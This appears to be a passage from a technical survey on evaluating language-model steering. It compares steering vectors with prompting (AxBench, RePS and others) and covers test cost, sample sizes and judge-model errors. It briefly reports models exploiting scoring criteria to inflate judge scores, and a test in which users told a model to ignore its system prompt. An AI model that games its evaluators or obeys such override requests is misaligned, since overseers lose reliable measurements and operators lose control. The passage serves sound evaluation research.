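Scoring several criteria separately reduces some bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that this cut self-preference by an average of 31.5%. Separate scoring doesn't stop a model from exploiting each criterion, and GPT-3.5's essay scores became inflated even though the rubric had four criteria. Adding a criterion for a known weakness can also lead to other exploits, as happened when the dialogue researchers added a measure of length.

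Limiting the number of rounds leaves fewer chances to find an error in the score and usually sacrifices little improvement. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), most of the gain on competition mathematics came from the first revision, and scores generally levelled off by the second or third. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that vague feedback often stopped helping or reduced quality after a few turns, while specific requests remained effective. But a limit can't prevent damage in the first round, when most models in the swapped-test experiment lost the most accuracy.

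Human spot checks are the only one of these defences that measures human judgment directly, but a small sample can miss rare faults. If 2% of revised answers contain a serious fault, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none. Calibrating a judge on a few human ratings has a similar problem. For the code-rating system, engineers scored 15 code directories, and Wahi describes tuning a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average. That model then supplied the reference scores for the other 39 directories. Its agreement with the engineers on the first 15 probably overstates its accuracy on the rest, because it was tuned to match those scores.

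Raters should see the first and last drafts in random order, without the judge's scores or any label showing which is the revision. Rating only the final drafts would not show whether revision made them better.

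## Testing a steered system against simpler alternatives

A steered system can outperform the unsteered model and still be the wrong choice, because a better prompt or a second attempt might work just as well with less effort. A useful test therefore compares steering with whatever the operator would otherwise do.

### The order of a test

As in a strength sweep, the operator first sets the target and the largest acceptable losses, such as a 3-point fall in accuracy. These limits should also cover side effects, for example by allowing no increase in harmful answers.

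The baselines should include at least the unsteered model, a carefully written prompt, and that prompt combined with steering. A steering vector also needs a random-direction control, and a method that generates several responses needs a comparison with the best of several fresh attempts. The baselines need as much tuning as the method. If the operator tries ten steering strengths but only one prompt, the result partly reflects the difference in tuning effort.

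The operator tunes everything on one set of prompts and runs the final test on another. Whether that test also needs new concepts depends on how the operator will use the system. A single vector for formality needs testing only on new prompts, but a tool meant to steer towards any concept has to be tested on concepts that were not in its training. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports separate results for new prompts about familiar concepts and for new concepts. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) does something in between, training on every concept but choosing each one's training rate from results on the other 499.

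After comparing averages, the operator can examine individual prompts. The most informative are those the model got right without steering and wrong with it, because they may share a feature that the operator can detect in advance. The whole test has to be repeated whenever the model changes, because a vector computed from one model's activations may do nothing useful in its successor, and the successor may follow a plain prompt well enough to make steering unnecessary.

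### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and internal steering on the same task. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while including an unrelated concept, such as terms related to apple trees. Each set of 500 concepts came from the labels of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 models.

A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored every response 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

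score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so a response that constantly mentions apple trees but ignores the instruction gets 0. For each concept, the researchers used five instructions to choose the steering strength and five others for the test. Five responses are little evidence about a single concept, but the average covers about 2,500 responses.

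| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations in several layers) | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

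For concepts from layer 20, prompting was barely ahead of LoReFT and full fine-tuning on the smaller model and led by about 0.3 points on the larger one. The two simplest forms of steering were far behind on both models.

The benchmark covers a narrow kind of steering. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that concepts taken from autoencoder features are often very specific, and that the test instructions weren't designed for them. A method that fails to make an answer about tax mention apple trees might still be good at making the answer polite.

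Poor labels may also explain part of the autoencoders' low score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features of Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". Steering with these features scored close to the LoRA result from AxBench on several of the site's forums, though still below prompting. But prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, so the new concepts may have been easier. If so, the comparison with LoRA favors the autoencoders, because the LoRA result came from the old concepts.

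### Better training for steering vectors

RePS narrows the gap by training the intervention on pairs of answers to the same instruction. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, use one answer with the concept, y⁺, and one without it, y⁻. When the software pushes towards the concept, training increases

Δ = (β/|y⁺|) log P(y⁺) − (1/|y⁻|) log P(y⁻)

Here P is the steered model's probability and |y| is an answer's length in tokens. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model assigns the concept answer a much lower probability than the ordinary one. A second term trains the opposite preference for when the concept's direction is removed from the activations, so the same vector can add or suppress the concept.

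An earlier method, BiPO, also used pairs of answers but kept the steered model close to the original. Its vectors scored at most 0.217 on the Gemma 2 tests. Wu and colleagues suggest that staying close to the original model kept the scores low, since that model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

| Method | 2B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
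| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| RePS, steering vector | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| RePS, LoRA | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| RePS, LoReFT | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

The 12B and 27B models are from the Gemma 3 family. Their tests used only 100 concepts and allowed longer answers, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the first two columns. Prompting scored highest on every model except the smallest. The best variant also changed with model size, and LoReFT ranked first on the 2B model but last on the 27B one. Someone who chose a variant by testing on a small model to save money could easily pick the wrong one for a larger model.

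Prompting was also better at suppressing a concept under normal conditions, scoring 1.258 against 1.031 for a RePS vector on the 27B model. But the vector did better when users told the model to ignore its system prompt. In that test, which covered 20 rules, such as format rules, the vector scored 0.734 and the system prompt 0.275. Users can't switch off a vector by sending a message. The vector's advantage depended on the layer. On the 9B model, steering scored 0.952 at layer 20 but only 0.518 at layer 31, about the same as prompting.

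### Where steering adds to a prompt

An instruction in the prompt changes the activations of some tokens strongly and barely affects others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, imitate the uneven pattern by computing the size of the push from the activation itself:

a′ = a + α max(0, a · w + b) z

Training sets the direction z, the weights w and the constant b, and the operator sets the strength α. The best version steers every layer and learns to reproduce the activations from answers where prompting succeeded. On AxBench, it beat prompting by 0.871 to 0.731 on the 2B model and 1.120 to 1.075 on the 9B model. Its answers on the 2B model were noticeably less relevant to the instruction, and the combined score only partly reflects this.

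Results differed for format instructions, such as writing in capital letters. The table shows the share of these instructions each model followed, with a judge's coherence score out of 100 in the last two columns. The version of the method used here steers one layer and is trained to make successful answers more likely.

| Model | Prompt | Steering | Both | Coherence, prompt | Coherence, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
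| Phi-3 mini | 72.5% | 62.8% | 89.8% | 84.6 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% | 54.9% | 83.2% | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 62.7% | 85.5% | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 66.1% | 93.1% | 94.8 | 94.6 |

The combination was clearly the most accurate on all four models, though coherence dropped somewhat on three. Steering alone was at a disadvantage because some instructions specify a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single vector for "sections" can't express. For an operator who can already write a prompt, the useful comparison is between the first and third columns.

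*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) found that whether prompting or steering works better depends on the task. Its method removes from a steering vector the directions in which other concepts vary as much as the target does. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting still scored higher on AxBench (1.03 against 0.84), but steering scored higher on expressing emotions (89.4 against 76.7, out of 100) and on a truthfulness test (92.2 against 71.9). The pattern was the same for two other models.

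The prompt in these comparisons was one short instruction, while the researchers tuned the steering settings separately for each concept. On the truthfulness test, the prompt lowered Gemma's score from its unsteered 79.5, so a better prompt would probably have reduced steering's lead. A test of 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B is more convincing, though it covered only five concepts. The share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt and from 93% to 80% with steering. The software adds a vector at every token, so its effect doesn't fade as the conversation grows.

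### Missing the request and changing something else

A single score doesn't show whether a model did too little of what the user asked or made changes the user didn't ask for. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) separates these errors by treating each text as a point whose coordinates are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each measured by a formula and scaled from 0 to 1. If z₀ is the original text, z\* the requested result and ẑ the model's rewrite, the steering error is the distance from ẑ to z\*.

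Miscalibration is the part of the error along the requested change, divided by the size of that change. Orthogonality is the part of the error at right angles to the requested change, divided by the size of the change the model actually made to the text. The ideal value for both is zero.

Suppose a text has a reading level of 0.3 and a length of 0.4, and the user wants a reading level of 0.7 with the length unchanged. The model returns a text with a reading level of 0.6 and a length of 0.7.

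| | Reading level | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Requested | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Model's rewrite | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The rewrite changes the reading level by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. It is also 0.3 longer than it should be. The total change to the text is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42, about 0.71. The total steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32. If we measured only reading level, this rewrite would look fairly successful.

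The example is close to what the models did. On 2,048 requests, the lowest median orthogonality for a single attempt was 0.718, from Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but still made many unrequested changes. Llama 3.3 70B's steering error rose from 0.404 on requests that followed the usual pattern to 0.535 on requests that went against it, such as making a text harder to read but less formal. A test made up of common requests would not reveal this weakness.

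More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration, but side effects remained severe. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding specific instructions and dropping the request to change nothing else cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Best-of-N sampling reduced both errors. With four attempts per request, the same 8B model had a median steering error of 0.404, lower than the 0.429 that GPT-4.1 achieved with one attempt. Each further doubling of the number of attempts, up to 128, lowered the error by at most 0.031.

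The best-of-N figures are a best case, because the software picked each winner using the same error that served as the final score. They show that the model can write better versions, but not that readers would prefer the ones the formulas picked. A model can also do well on orthogonality by copying the original text, since a copy contains no unintended changes. Llama 3.1 8B did this on 13% of prompts in a simpler test with two coordinates, so the two errors have to be read together.

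### Comparing methods at equal cost

A draft with eight revisions uses nine generations, so the natural baseline is the best of nine independent samples. If the loop has a verifier, the same verifier should choose among the samples. Without a verifier, the operator can use majority voting for short answers or a judge for longer texts.

The cost of nine generations can vary because a revision prompt also contains earlier drafts and feedback. Suppose the task takes 200 tokens, each draft 300 and each report 100, and a generated token costs five times as much as a prompt token. The cost column therefore counts each generated token as five prompt tokens.

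| Method | Prompt tokens | Generated tokens | Cost | Equivalent fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine fresh samples | 1,800 | 2,700 | 15,300 | 9 |
| Eight revisions, latest draft only | 5,000 | 2,700 | 18,500 | 11 |
| Eight revisions, full dialogue | 16,200 | 2,700 | 29,700 | 17 |

A loop that keeps the full dialogue should therefore be compared with about 17 independent samples. Software that stores and reuses the earlier computation would lower that number, while a separately written critique in each round would raise it. Loops that stop early use fewer tokens, so the comparison should be based on the average number used. It should also account for time, since independent samples can run in parallel but each revision has to wait for the one before it.

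Classifier-free guidance takes twice the usual computation, so it has to give better results than two ordinary samples or a larger model that uses the same computation. Most of the work in using a fixed steering vector is tuning it, which is only worthwhile if the operator uses the vector often.

### How many prompts a test needs

Small tests often miss real harm. Suppose steering lowers accuracy from 80% to 77%. If the steered and unsteered models answer different prompts, the number of prompts each needs is about

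n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The result is about 2,900 prompts per condition. With 200 per condition, the chance of detecting the fall is only about 11%.

Pairing, which means giving both versions the same prompts, usually reduces this number. Prompts that both versions get right, or both get wrong, then cancel out, and only the changed answers add noise. If steering spoils a share b of all answers and repairs a share c, the formula becomes

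n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

| Answers spoiled | Answers repaired | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 600 |
| 10% | 7% | 1,500 |
| 18.4% | 15.4% | 2,900 |

Accuracy falls by 3 points in every row. In the last row, the two sets of answers are no more alike than expected by chance, so pairing saves no prompts. Greedy decoding helps keep a test near the top of the table. Generating more responses to the same few prompts is a poor substitute for new prompts because it can't show how steering affects other kinds of questions.

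A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that steering is harmless. If steering spoils 6 answers out of 200 and repairs 4, the loss is 1 point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2-point gain to a 4-point loss. An operator who can tolerate a loss of at most 3 points can't rule out a larger one from this test. With the same rates on 600 prompts, the largest loss in the interval is 2.8 points, which is just within the limit. Similarly, a model that refuses all of 300 harmful requests in a test might still comply with as many as 1% of them in general.

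### What perplexity and judge models miss

Unusual subjects raise perplexity, so comparing steered text with unsteered text can make a change of topic look like damage. Using more prompts doesn't fix this. Text from a model prompted to write about the same concept is a better reference. Suppose unsteered answers have a perplexity of 14, answers steered towards volcanoes 22, and answers prompted to mention volcanoes 20. The change of topic then accounts for 6 of the 8 points of increase.

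Judge models can assess more qualities, but they make errors. Jørgensen and Hansen found several responses that matched the requested concept but got a concept score of 0, which makes the overall score 0 under AxBench's rule. If the judge makes this mistake equally often for every method, all the scores shrink in proportion and the ranking stays the same. If it overlooks subtle mentions more often than blatant ones, it favours less subtle methods. Danish students in a trial gave some higher scores than the judge did, but the trial was too small to show whether the judge favours particular methods.

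Xenos and colleagues ran a larger check, in which 23 people rated 296 responses. The people and the judge ranked the five systems in the same order, although the judge was stricter about fluency. This is good evidence that the judge can compare one steering method with another. But none of the five systems used prompting, so the check doesn't show whether the judge compares steering with prompting fairly.

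An operator's blind check should include responses from the best simple baseline. The final test also needs human raters, or a judge that the operator didn't use for tuning.
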